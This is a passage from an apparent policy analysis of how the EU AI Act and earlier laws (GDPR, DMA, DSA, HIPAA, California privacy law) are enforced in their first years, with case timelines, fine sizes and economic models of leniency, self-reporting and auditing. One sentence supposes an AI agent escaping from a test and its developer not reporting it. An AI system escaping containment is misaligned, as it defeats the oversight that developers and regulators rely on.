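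The first two fines came in April 2025. Apple had to pay €500 million because it stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had to pay €200 million because it made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying for a subscription and letting it combine their data for personalised advertising. Both companies appealed.

The Commission justified these fines by the gravity and duration of the breaches, and announced no discount for the law being new. Meta's fine covers only March to November 2024. Meta changed its advertising model that November, which ended the period covered by the fine but did not spare it a fine for the previous eight months. A model provider that repairs a breach after August 2026 can likewise still be fined for it, since the AI Act gives providers no right to cure a breach without penalty.

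Google's case took 15 months longer. The Commission sent Google its preliminary findings in March 2025, then gave it extra time in 2026 to improve its proposals, according to IO+'s *Google ordered to pay €890M in EU antitrust ruling* (2026). On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €460 million over search and €430 million over its app store. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) calls the total the largest for a single company under the Act. The Commission gave Google 60 days to end both practices or risk daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

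The extra time did produce results. IO+ reports that Google had begun testing changes to its search results, which the Commission called "substantial progress", and had offered to apply similar principles to its AI-written answers. It is impossible to know whether Google would have offered as much after a quicker fine.

Taking action against prominent American companies also causes political trouble. According to Kirkwood, earlier reports claimed that the Commission had delayed the decision because of how President Trump might react. EU officials denied that trade tensions had affected the timing. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) links the two subjects in its headline, and Soares reports that Trump accused Brussels of "robbing" American companies. The AI Office will face the same pressure, because most providers of the most advanced models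 are American. Starting with a small European provider would avoid that pressure, but would invite accusations that the Office was afraid of the large ones.

### Sephora and TikTok Lite

California's attorney general reached his first public settlement under the state's consumer privacy act in August 2022, about two years after the act became enforceable. The cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million.

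Sephora had let other companies put tracking software on its website in return for analytics and advertising benefits, and told customers that it did not sell their data. The attorney general argued that this exchange was a "sale" even though no money changed hands for the data, because the act covers any "valuable consideration". Sephora also ignored a signal that some web browsers send automatically to refuse the sale of their users' data. It could have avoided the case by correcting these problems within the act's 30-day cure period, but did not.

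The settlement required Sephora to change its notices, respect the browser signal and report to the attorney general on its progress. On the day he announced the settlement, the attorney general also sent notices to other businesses that ignored the signal. Every retailer with similar trackers could see from this one small case how the state interpreted the word "sale". But Sephora did not admit liability, and no court had to decide whether the attorney general's interpretation was right, so another company could have contested it without having to overcome a precedent.

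Of these cases, the European Commission's settlement with TikTok is the closest to the AI Act's safety duties. In April 2024 TikTok released an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess a new feature's risks before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed whether the scheme was addictive, particularly for children.

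The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and said it intended to order TikTok to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. TikTok also promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that got round this commitment. The Commission made these promises binding on 5 August, 105 days after it opened the case.

A provider that releases a model without the risk assessment required by Article 55 would have done something similar. The TikTok case suggests that a credible threat of interim measures can get a risky product off the market far sooner than a fine could. The threat worked partly because TikTok had little to lose by giving up the reward programme, which had run for about two weeks in two countries. A company that earned most of its income from its main model would have much more reason to fight.

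TikTok paid no fine, and the Commission never decided whether the scheme was addictive or what a proper risk assessment should have contained. A platform planning a similar scheme therefore knows that it must assess the risks, but knows little about how thorough the assessment must be. The Digital Services Act does at least let the Commission fine a company directly for breaking a commitment like TikTok's, a power that the AI Act does not expressly give it over model providers.

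### Italy's fine on OpenAI

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data, had not properly informed people, had no system for checking users' ages and had failed to report a March 2023 data breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision.

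The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante had no power to impose the fine, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. When a company processes data across the EU, the GDPR normally gives the lead to the authority in the country where the company has its main establishment. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so at first each national authority could act. But on 15 February 2024 Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should then have transferred its case to Ireland, even though it had lawfully opened the case three weeks earlier.

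The Garante had argued that it could keep the parts of the case about breaches already complete by that date, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing breaches. The court rejected this distinction, reasoning that it is not always clear whether a breach is complete or continuing, and that an authority's power to act should not depend on the answer. The AI Office faces the same uncertainty over breaches from the AI Act's first year, although there it affects the fine and not the Office's power to act.

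*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for conduct around a product's launch. Part of the dispute is over the word "mainly" in a European Data Protection Board opinion that the court relied on. The opinion said that questions about a change of establishment "mainly" concern continuing breaches, and the court took this to mean that completed ones could be covered too. *Establish, Then Escape?* suggests that the Court of Justice may have to settle the matter. In March 2026 the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal.

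The French case against Google depended on the same rule but had the opposite result. The CNIL had jurisdiction because nobody in Google's European offices had decided how Android used data before 22 January 2019, when Google's Irish subsidiary received new responsibilities for data processing. The CNIL had issued its decision one day earlier. If it had taken a year longer, it might have had to hand the case to Ireland's regulator, as the Garante did.

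A model provider cannot use this defence against the AI Office, since only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The provider can still look for procedural mistakes, and the Italian case shows that a regulator can lose years of work on the substance of a case because of one mistake. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled fine as the only final GDPR decision on the launch of generative AI.

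Cross-Border Data Forum reports a second defeat from the same month, when a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine that Amazon had received in 2021 over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality before choosing the sanction. The AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so the AI Office would be wise to gather evidence of what a provider's managers knew, even when the breach itself is clear.

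The Garante had more success with a quicker measure, a temporary ban in March 2023 on ChatGPT processing Italian users' data. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data in training and introduced age checks. The court's 2026 judgment did not undo any of this. Ireland's authority achieved something similar in August 2024, when it asked a court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts. X agreed to stop for good, and the case ended within about a month without a fine.

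### Eight years without a penalty

The United States' medical privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) became binding on most hospitals, doctors and insurers in April 2003. The federal health department received tens of thousands of complaints in the following years but did not impose its first civil penalty until February 2011.

The department preferred to help organisations comply, and its own enforcement rules required it to seek their cooperation first where practicable. Before 2009 the law also capped penalties at $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement. An organisation could often avoid even these by showing that it had a reasonable excuse and had corrected the problem within 30 days. Officials therefore had little to gain from spending months on a contested case.

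The first payment came in July 2008, when the hospital group Providence Health & Services agreed to a $100,000 settlement after losing unencrypted laptops and other devices with the records of more than 386,000 patients. Congress raised the penalties sharply in 2009. The first actual penalty, in 2011, was $4.3 million against Cignet Health, a group of Maryland clinics that had refused to give 41 patients copies of their own records. About $3 million of it was for failing to cooperate with the investigation.

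Cignet was about as clear a case as a regulator could hope for, and the company did not contest the penalty, so the case did little to define the vaguer parts of the rules, such as what safeguards a hospital needs. The eight years do not prove that hospitals ignored the law, because the department persuaded many of them to change their practices without a penalty. But hospitals had no example of how large the penalty for a serious breach might be.

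### How long the cases took and what they cost

The table shows the number of full months from the day a breach could first be punished to the day of the decision. The GDPR was more than four years old when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so that row starts from the launch instead.

| Case | Punishable from | Decision | Months | Sanction | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL and Google, GDPR | 25 May 2018 | 21 January 2019 | 7 | €50 million | Upheld in 2020 |
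| UK and British Airways, GDPR | 25 May 2018 | 16 October 2020 | 28 | £20 million | No appeal |
| California and Sephora, privacy act | 1 July 2020 | 24 August 2022 | 25 | $1.2 million | Settled |
| Commission and TikTok Lite, Digital Services Act | Late August 2023 | 5 August 2024 | 11 | None | Settled by commitments |
| Commission and X, Digital Services Act | Late August 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 27 | €120 million | Appeal filed in 2026 |
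| Commission and Apple, Digital Markets Act | 7 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 13 | €500 million | Appeal filed in 2025 |
| Commission and Meta, Digital Markets Act | 7 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 13 | €200 million | Appeal filed in 2025 |
| Commission and Google, Digital Markets Act | 7 March 2024 | 23 July 2026 | 28 | €890 million | Google considering an appeal in July 2026 |
| US health department and Cignet, HIPAA | 14 April 2003 | 4 February 2011 | 93 | $4.3 million | No appeal |
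| Italy and OpenAI, GDPR | 30 November 2022 (launch) | 2 November 2024 | 23 | €15 million | Annulled in 2026 |

Apart from the HIPAA, OpenAI and CNIL cases, every payment came between 13 and 28 months after enforcement began. The same interval under the AI Act would put the first fine between September 2027 and December 2028, so the absence of one in December 2026, four months after the Commission's powers began, is not a sign of weak enforcement. If there were still none in 2029, the AI Office would be slower than every regulator here except the American health department.

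The fines also tend to be a small fraction of the legal maximum. Google's fine in 2019 was a little over 1% of the maximum, and British Airways' was about 4%. Each fine on Apple, Meta and Google under the Digital Markets Act was between 1% and 2% of the maximum, judging by their worldwide revenue. An AI company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum of €600 million under the AI Act, so a fine of 1% to 4% of that maximum would be €6 million to €24 million.

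X may be an exception. The Digital Services Act caps fines at 6% of yearly revenue, and outside estimates put X's revenue below $3 billion. Its €120 million fine would then be most of the maximum, unless the Commission also counted the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies.

None of the regulators said they had reduced a fine because the law was new, and the French court dismissed Google's arguments on this point. The fines were still far below the maximum, possibly because the regulators were being cautious. A company can therefore hope for a moderate first fine, but it has no good precedent for asking a court to reduce one because the law was new.

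These figures are at best a rough guide, because they come from well-known cases, which favours large companies and regulators that completed their investigations. In 2023 authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also began looking into ChatGPT. After the Italian fine, one authority's representative said its own decision on OpenAI was ready, but by March 2026 no authority other than Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. A table of completed cases omits these investigations, which makes enforcement look faster than it is.

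Most of the cases also concern personal data or the conduct of platforms, where the regulator can often see the breach directly, as the CNIL could by counting clicks. To judge whether a provider has adequately assessed the risk that its model will help someone build a weapon, the AI Office would need access to confidential tests and experts who can interpret them, and those experts may well disagree. The British Airways case, which concerned the quality of security, and the TikTok Lite case, which concerned the quality of a risk assessment, come closest to requiring this kind of judgement. The British Airways case took more than two years and ended in a much reduced fine. The TikTok Lite case ended before anyone had to say what a good assessment was.

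## Does leniency at the start help or harm later compliance?

Leniency in a law's first year gives companies time to learn what the law requires, but it can also lead them to expect leniency later. AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured which effect is stronger, so the evidence comes mainly from studies of polluting factories and taxpayers.

### The expected penalty

*Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, treats lawbreaking as a choice based on costs and benefits. In this model, a company that cares only about money complies if the expected penalty, p × F, is greater than its gain from a breach, G, where F is the sanction and p is the probability of having to pay it.

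Suppose a provider would gain €40 million by skipping a model's required risk assessment, because it would save on testing and reach the market sooner. If it expects a 25% chance of a €200 million fine, the expected penalty is €50 million, so it complies.

Now suppose the provider sees a 50% chance that the legislature will postpone enforcement again, in which case it would never pay a penalty for this breach. The expected penalty falls to €25 million, so the provider decides to wait instead of complying. It would do the same if it put the chance of postponement anywhere above 20%, because the expected penalty would then be less than €40 million.

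Becker also counted the cost of fighting crime. As Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, this means the policy that minimises society's total loss tolerates some crime. A regulator can save money by investigating less and fining more, since a 10% chance of a €500 million fine has the same expected value as a 25% chance of a €200 million fine.

If the first fines under the AI Act are as small a share of the maximum as most fines under earlier digital laws, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would pay at most about €24 million. That would not deter a provider that stood to gain €40 million by breaking the rules, even if the fine were certain. The Act would deter such a provider only if the provider also feared other losses, such as lost sales if the Commission ordered its model off the market.

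The model leaves out several things that matter to real companies. A provider that skips safety tests may lose customers and staff if the public finds out, even if no regulator acts. Many engineers run these tests because their profession expects it. Some breaches are honest mistakes, and a company that doesn't know about a duty hasn't weighed the penalty for ignoring it.

Companies also have to guess p. Under a new law they have few past cases to go by, so the regulator's first decisions may strongly influence their guesses.

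### Reasons to start gently

Complying with a new duty often costs most at the beginning. The first provider to assess the risk of losing control of a model has to develop its own methods, while later ones can copy them and hire experienced evaluators. If this reduced the gain from skipping the assessment from €40 million in the first year to €20 million in the second, an expected penalty of €25 million would deter providers from skipping it only in the second year.

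However, if every provider waits for another to do the early work, the assessment will be just as expensive a year later. This is a reason to make the duty binding from the start, even if penalties come later.

Leniency can also help when a duty is unclear. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Richard Craswell and John Calfee, 1986) showed that a company slightly unsure what the law requires may do more than necessary, because a little extra effort greatly reduces its risk of a penalty. If the company has almost no idea what the law requires, extra effort barely changes that risk, so it may do too little.

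Excessive caution could lead a provider to keep a useful and reasonably safe model out of the EU. Lower penalties would reduce that caution, but they would also give companies that are doing too little less reason to improve. Clear guidance helps with both problems, so unclear duties justify leniency more before the guidance appears than after.

### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

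A company that fears a large fine has reason to hide its breaches. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that a regulator can encourage companies to report their own breaches without weakening deterrence.

In a model of self-reporting, the regulator examines people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on those it finds have committed a harmful act. Anyone who reports their act before being examined pays a smaller sanction, r, with certainty. Offenders report if r is no more than p × s. If the regulator sets r equal to p × s, or very slightly below it, the average sanction for breaking the law is the same as it would be without self-reporting, so the same people break it.

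The provider in the example faces a 25% chance of a €200 million fine, which is an expected fine of €50 million. If the regulator charges €49 million for a reported breach, a provider that has already committed a breach will report it, because €49 million is less than the expected fine. A provider that is still deciding whether to commit a breach will comply, because €49 million is more than the €40 million it would gain.

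The regulator saves money because it no longer has to examine companies that report themselves. Suppose 20 of 100 companies break a rule, and the regulator examines a quarter of all companies. Without self-reporting, it carries out 25 examinations. With self-reporting, the 20 offenders come forward, and the regulator examines only 20 companies, a quarter of the other 80.

The discount has to be partial. If the regulator waived the whole €49 million, the provider could skip the assessment, report the breach and keep its €40 million. The threat against companies that stay silent also has to be believable. If the provider thinks there is a 50% chance that the rules will never be enforced, its expected penalty for staying silent is €25 million, and it won't report the breach and pay €49 million.

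Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done. An AI developer may not know until it searches its records, as Anthropic did. A developer that would be fined for anything it found might prefer not to look, so a discount may have to be larger to make searching worthwhile. An early report can also help other developers prevent the same accident. The model leaves out this benefit, which could matter more in AI safety than saving on examinations.

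### Why expected relief can discourage preparation

Companies often know that a law is coming before they know its details. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that they should normally bear the risk of legal change, just as they bear market risk. If they expect the government to protect them from a new law, they have less reason to prepare for it.

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares leniency at the start to government relief for people who build on land that floods. People who must bear their own losses build less where floods are likely. If the government promises to cover half of any loss, people ignore that half and build too much.

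For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a secure test environment that costs €10 million to build now or €30 million to add after a law requires it. If the developer sees a 50% chance of such a law, waiting has an expected cost of €15 million, so it builds now. If it expects the law to exempt existing facilities, waiting costs nothing.

Kaplow argues that delaying a law is usually a worse form of relief than exempting existing investments, because new investments also escape the law during the delay. Companies may hurry to invest before the deadline. He generally prefers applying part of a reform immediately. The last steps of a reform often add little, so applying 90% of it at once may lose far less than 10% of the benefit. By that reasoning, a legislature worried about the cost of model evaluations could require tests for the most dangerous capabilities now and the other tests later.

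These arguments assume that new laws are generally improvements and that companies can anticipate them. Kaplow acknowledges that governments make mistakes. He also says he is offering a framework, not recommending particular transition rules. He adds that readers sometimes took his 1986 article to go further than he intended.

Relief may also be necessary to get a law passed, because it reduces opposition from companies the law would hurt. Kaplow replies that relief could help pass bad laws just as well, and that the companies that get it may be the ones with the most political influence.

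### The temptation to postpone again

Even a government that sincerely plans to enforce a law on time may change its mind. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem, known as time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The best policy to announce in advance may no longer look best when the time comes to carry it out.

They too used the example of a flood plain, where a government may want to discourage building by refusing to pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so people who foresee this build there anyway.

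The same can happen with a deadline for an AI law. Beforehand, the regulator wants companies to believe that it will enforce the law, so that they prepare. If most are still unprepared by the deadline, enforcing the law could disrupt many useful products, and a postponement may look sensible. A company that expects its competitors to be late therefore has less reason to be on time.

The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties and Colorado's repeated postponements could encourage companies to expect further delays, although the EU had practical reasons for its postponement. But the EU kept August 2026 as the enforcement date for general-purpose models, which gave their providers some evidence that it would not postpone every deadline.

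### When to exempt past conduct

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, disagrees with Kaplow about exemptions for existing activities. He argues that a new rule can be right for newcomers but wasteful for companies that have already invested in safety.

In his example, a company has bought a device that reduces the risk of an accident to 7%. It then learns that an accident would cause $700,000 of harm. A newcomer should buy a better device, which costs $20,000 and reduces the risk to 5%. Keeping the old device leaves an expected harm of $49,000. Switching costs $20,000 and leaves an expected harm of $35,000, a total of $55,000. The law should therefore let the company keep the old device.

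The answer changes if an accident would cause $900,000 of harm and a $22,000 device would reduce the risk to 4%. The company should then switch, because keeping the old device means $63,000 of expected harm, while switching costs $58,000 in total ($22,000 for the device plus $36,000 of expected harm).

This reasoning applies only to precautions that last. A company that inspects its tanks for leaks has to pay for each inspection, whatever it did last year, so Shavell sees no reason to exempt it from a new rule on how often to inspect. A company that took no precautions before also has a weaker case for exemption, because a new device would provide the whole benefit of protection, not just an improvement on an older device. Such a company may still deserve an exemption if installing the device in an existing factory is much more expensive than in a new one.

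The AI Act's extension to August 2027 for older models applies equally to all of a provider's duties. On Shavell's reasoning, extra time is easiest to justify for changes that would require retraining a model or recovering lost records. It is harder to justify for incident reporting, which a provider can start at about the same cost for an old model as for a new one.

Shavell replies to Kaplow that a well-designed exemption doesn't block useful changes, because the regulator grants it only where the change would cost more than it is worth. He also argues that it doesn't discourage companies from preparing, because earlier rules already determined which precautions they took. This second argument applies poorly to AI developers, because the AI Act set no duties for general-purpose models before August 2025. Developers were largely free to choose how carefully to test their models, and the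 prospect of an exemption could have influenced that choice.

The two also differ about risk. Kaplow expects companies to insure themselves against legal change or spread the risk among many shareholders. In 2008 Shavell agreed that private insurance generally made financial relief unnecessary. But in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2024), he finds that this insurance is largely unavailable, because a change in the law causes many companies losses at once. He concludes that new standards should generally be somewhat weaker than they would be if companies could insure. This supports relief more strongly for a start-up whose founders have most of their wealth in it than for a large developer with thousands of shareholders.

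### Old coal plants in the United States

Exemptions with no end date can do lasting damage. The US Clean Air Act required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive pollution controls but exempted existing ones. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, calls this the most notorious example of excessive relief, because it can give owners a reason to keep old plants running and invest less in cleaner ones.

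Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, measured the effect of exempting older coal boilers from the emissions rules for new ones. Thirty years after the rules began, an exemption still made a boiler 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year and increased its operation by about 800 hours a year. Without the exemption, these boilers would have emitted a third less sulphur dioxide per year. The researchers estimated that the exemptions cost society up to $65 billion a year, although they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

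Coal plant owners could lose the exemption if they made major modifications. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* reports some evidence that the risk of enforcement made owners invest less in their plants. The AI Act creates a similar incentive because high-risk systems already on the market mostly stay outside it unless their design changes significantly. A supplier might leave a flawed recruitment tool unchanged because a redesign would bring it under the Act. The damage is likely to be smaller than with coal plants, since companies replace software much sooner than boilers.

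### What one fine does to other companies

A fine may influence companies that the regulator has not fined. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) estimated how an additional fine on an American pulp and paper plant changed water pollution violations at that plant and at others in the same state.

One additional fine reduced the state's violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. For example, a rate of 3% would fall to about 1%. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the plant that paid. Shimshack and Ward explain this by the regulator's reputation, since plants that see another plant fined think they are more likely to be fined themselves. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect of this kind.

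A regulator that imposes no fines in its first year therefore also loses the effect those fines would have had on other companies. But these results suggest that a lenient first year need not do lasting harm, because a fine can quickly improve the regulator's reputation even if it comes later. The rules for these plants had existed for many years, so most of their operators presumably understood what they had to do. A fine would probably help less where companies are still unsure what the law requires.

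### Discounts for disclosed pollution

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has let companies avoid all or most of the punitive part of a penalty if they find a violation, report it promptly and correct it. The agency waives all of that part if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, and normally 75% if it did not. It can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the law. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

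If the agency recovers those savings, a company that reports its own breach cannot profit from it. In the earlier example, the provider could avoid a fine but would have to give up the €40 million it saved.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts this, because a reduced penalty for disclosing is worth more to a company that expects to be caught.

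*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, even though regulators then inspected them less. Toffel and Short compared them with similar facilities that had not disclosed violations. They could not assign facilities to the programme at random, however, and managers who volunteer to report a violation may already be planning to do better.

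In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies reported themselves with those that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. If AI developers behaved the same way, they might tell the AI Office about late documentation but not about an agent that had escaped from a test.

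### Repeated tax amnesties

A tax amnesty lets people pay overdue tax with reduced penalties or none. Many American states have offered one, some several times, which makes amnesties a useful test of whether people learn to expect forgiveness.

*Amazing Grace* (1990), by James Alm, Michael McKee and William Beck, tested the effect of tax amnesties in a laboratory. Participants earned money, decided how much of it to report and risked an audit. Compliance generally fell after an amnesty, but rose when the experimenters combined it with stricter enforcement. Little money was at stake, and participants had no reputation or business to protect.

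Tax revenue data also suggest that repeated amnesties do harm. Hari Luitel and Russell Sobel found in *The Revenue Impact of Repeated Tax Amnesties* (2007) that later amnesties raised less money in the short run than the first and caused larger losses over time. A single amnesty may do little harm. In a 1993 study of Colorado's 1985 amnesty, Alm and Beck found no lasting effect on tax collections.

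A tax amnesty forgives people for breaking rules they have known for years, while a grace period covers new rules. Taxpayers therefore have less of an excuse than companies adjusting to a new rule, but they can learn to expect forgiveness, just as companies can after several deadlines have moved.

### The first months of the GDPR

The closest evidence from digital regulation concerns the GDPR. Companies had two years to prepare before it began to apply in May 2018, and authorities could punish breaches from the first day. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and counted the outside technology companies whose tools each site used, for example to show advertisements or measure traffic. These companies often receive visitors' personal data.

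In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of outside companies that supply web tools by 15% for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the reduction had disappeared overall but persisted for advertising companies, which regulators had scrutinised most. Websites may have feared strict enforcement at first and relaxed when few penalties followed. They may also have learned that some of the tools were lawful, or found new ones that were. The number of tools is only a rough measure of compliance.

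California's cure period produced faster results, at least among businesses that received a notice. In July 2021 the state's attorney general reported that 75% of businesses notified under the privacy act had complied within the 30 days allowed. The others were still within their 30 days or under investigation. These figures show that many businesses will fix a problem when the state points it out, but they don't cover businesses that waited for a notice and never received one.

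### Which kinds of leniency do the least harm?

Early leniency is less likely to harm later compliance if companies expect it only once. A fixed end date helps, but companies will also look at whether the government has kept to earlier dates. A regulator that extends a grace period can limit the harm by extending it only for duties that still lack guidance and enforcing the rest on time.

It also helps to grant leniency only to companies that disclose their problems and fix them. A company that can avoid a fine without doing anything has no financial reason to prepare until the grace period is nearly over. If it must report its gaps and fix them by a deadline, the regulator at least learns where the problems are. Evidence from the Audit Policy suggests this works best when companies that stay silent face a real risk of punishment.

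The effect of leniency also depends on when the regulator announces it. If a regulator promises in January not to punish that year's breaches, companies can plan to commit them. If it unexpectedly forgives the breaches in December, the decision cannot have influenced what companies had already done. But they will remember it when the next law takes effect, and those that spent money to comply on time will feel they wasted it. An early promise with strict conditions avoids some of these problems, because companies know in advance what they must do to benefit.

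The EU's decision to delay fines for the first year of its rules probably weakened deterrence most for brief breaches, including some of the ones that matter most for safety. A provider with no copyright policy could expect fines from August 2026 if it still had none, so it had to have one by then. For a breach that was over before that date, such as reporting an incident three months late, the expected fine was close to zero.

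### From factories and taxpayers to AI developers

Evidence about thousands of factories or taxpayers applies only loosely to a few very large companies. A tax authority can audit only a small share of returns, so p depends mostly on whom it selects. The AI Office can question every developer of the most advanced models, and it questioned about ten of them in August 2026. For these developers, p depends more on whether the Office can recognise a false or incomplete answer and is willing to fine a company that can afford years of litigation.

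The gains from breaking the rules may also be far larger. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days of sales. A developer that expects to win a lasting lead by releasing a model a month early might do so even if it were sure to be fined. Strict enforcement from the first day would not deter such a developer unless the Commission could also keep the model off the market.

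Fining one AI developer could influence the others at least as much as fining one paper mill influences other mills. There are few AI developers, they follow each other closely, and a fine on one would be international news. But they also know how their circumstances differ. A fine for a missing training-data summary might lead other providers to publish theirs without changing how they test for loss of control.

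The findings on self-reporting probably apply best to AI, because AI developers, like factory managers, know far more about their own failures than the regulator does. Regulators would need to adapt the Audit Policy's exclusion of violations that cause serious harm. An AI developer may learn most from an accident that nearly caused a disaster, and a regulator has good reason to reward it for reporting one. Leniency makes much less sense for a developer that knowingly releases a dangerous model, since a promise to repair the breach does little good if the harm is irreversible.

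## Which enforcement designs make a new standard credible?

A lenient start does less harm if companies expect the regulator to get stricter with those that keep breaking the rules. Companies will expect this only if the regulator has sanctions it is willing to use, a way to check what companies tell it, and enough staff to run a case.

### Penalties that rise with a company's record

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators should handle most cases at the base, by persuading companies to comply. If a company resists, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one. At the top, it suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

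Ayres and Braithwaite thought that persuasion works better when the regulator can escalate to severe sanctions. But a regulator whose only sanction is to close a business will hardly ever use it, and companies know this. Intermediate sanctions give the regulator threats it could plausibly carry out.

Suppose a repair costs a company €30 million, and without it the company will commit three more breaches after its first. With a flat fine of €8 million per breach, the company doesn't make the repair, because the three later fines total only €24 million. It pays €32 million in fines for all four breaches. If the regulator instead charges €2 million for the first breach and €15 million for each later one, the company faces another €45 million in fines, so it makes the repair and pays only the first €2 million fine.

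When the US Environmental Protection Agency enforces air pollution rules, it classes the worst and most persistent offenders as "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that without this escalation, pollution damage would have been 164% higher for the same total in fines, and that keeping damage at its actual level would have required 519% more in fines.

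The 2018 draft by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer describes a Texas oil refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011, after workers closed the wrong valve and caused a leak. When the refinery had another minor release in 2012, the regulator doubled the fine because of this status. The refinery lost the status in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control.

These estimates come from a simulation, since the agency never abolished escalation. Blundell and his co-authors inferred from seven years of data what fines, inspections and repairs cost each plant, then calculated how plants would behave under other rules. In the draft, making penalties rise more steeply had little further effect. A regulator may therefore get most of the benefit from moderate escalation.

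The main objection is that escalation suits breaches a company can repeat and repair. A plant that emits slightly too much this quarter can install a filter before the next. If a developer releases a model that helps someone build a weapon, a warning letter for the first offence is no use. A regulator of AI developers needs to be able to start near the top of the penalty scale when the danger is great.

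The EU's rules for model providers come fairly close to the enforcement pyramid, since the AI Office can escalate from informal dialogue to requests for information, evaluations, fines and withdrawal from the market. But Article 101 does not list earlier breaches among the factors for setting a fine, and a case that ends in commitments from the provider leaves no finding of a breach. The Office may therefore have little formal record to justify a higher fine the next time.

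New York triples its maximum penalty for later violations, but even the higher amount is small for a large developer. California's SB 53 keeps the same maximum for repeat violations and provides no formal warning or order that the state could use before seeking a penalty. South Korea's ministry moves from orders to fines, as the pyramid suggests, but the maximum fine is so low that it adds almost nothing to the order.

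### Who pays the auditor

Higher penalties for repeat offenders are useless if the regulator never learns about the breaches. Many regulators rely on private auditors, but the companies usually choose and pay them, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They took 473 industrial plants that had to submit yearly audits, and randomly chose half of them for a new system with four changes:

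- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent technicians returned without warning to repeat a random sample of the readings. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

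Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Some plants paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so their auditors presumably skipped some. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. Plants in the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most.

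The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But they have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

The old system's strict rules did not work well while the plants paid the auditors and almost nobody checked the readings. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

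### Where to look

A regulator also has to decide where to send its own inspectors. Random inspections seem fair and are hard to predict, but adding them raised compliance only slightly in another Gujarat experiment. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random.

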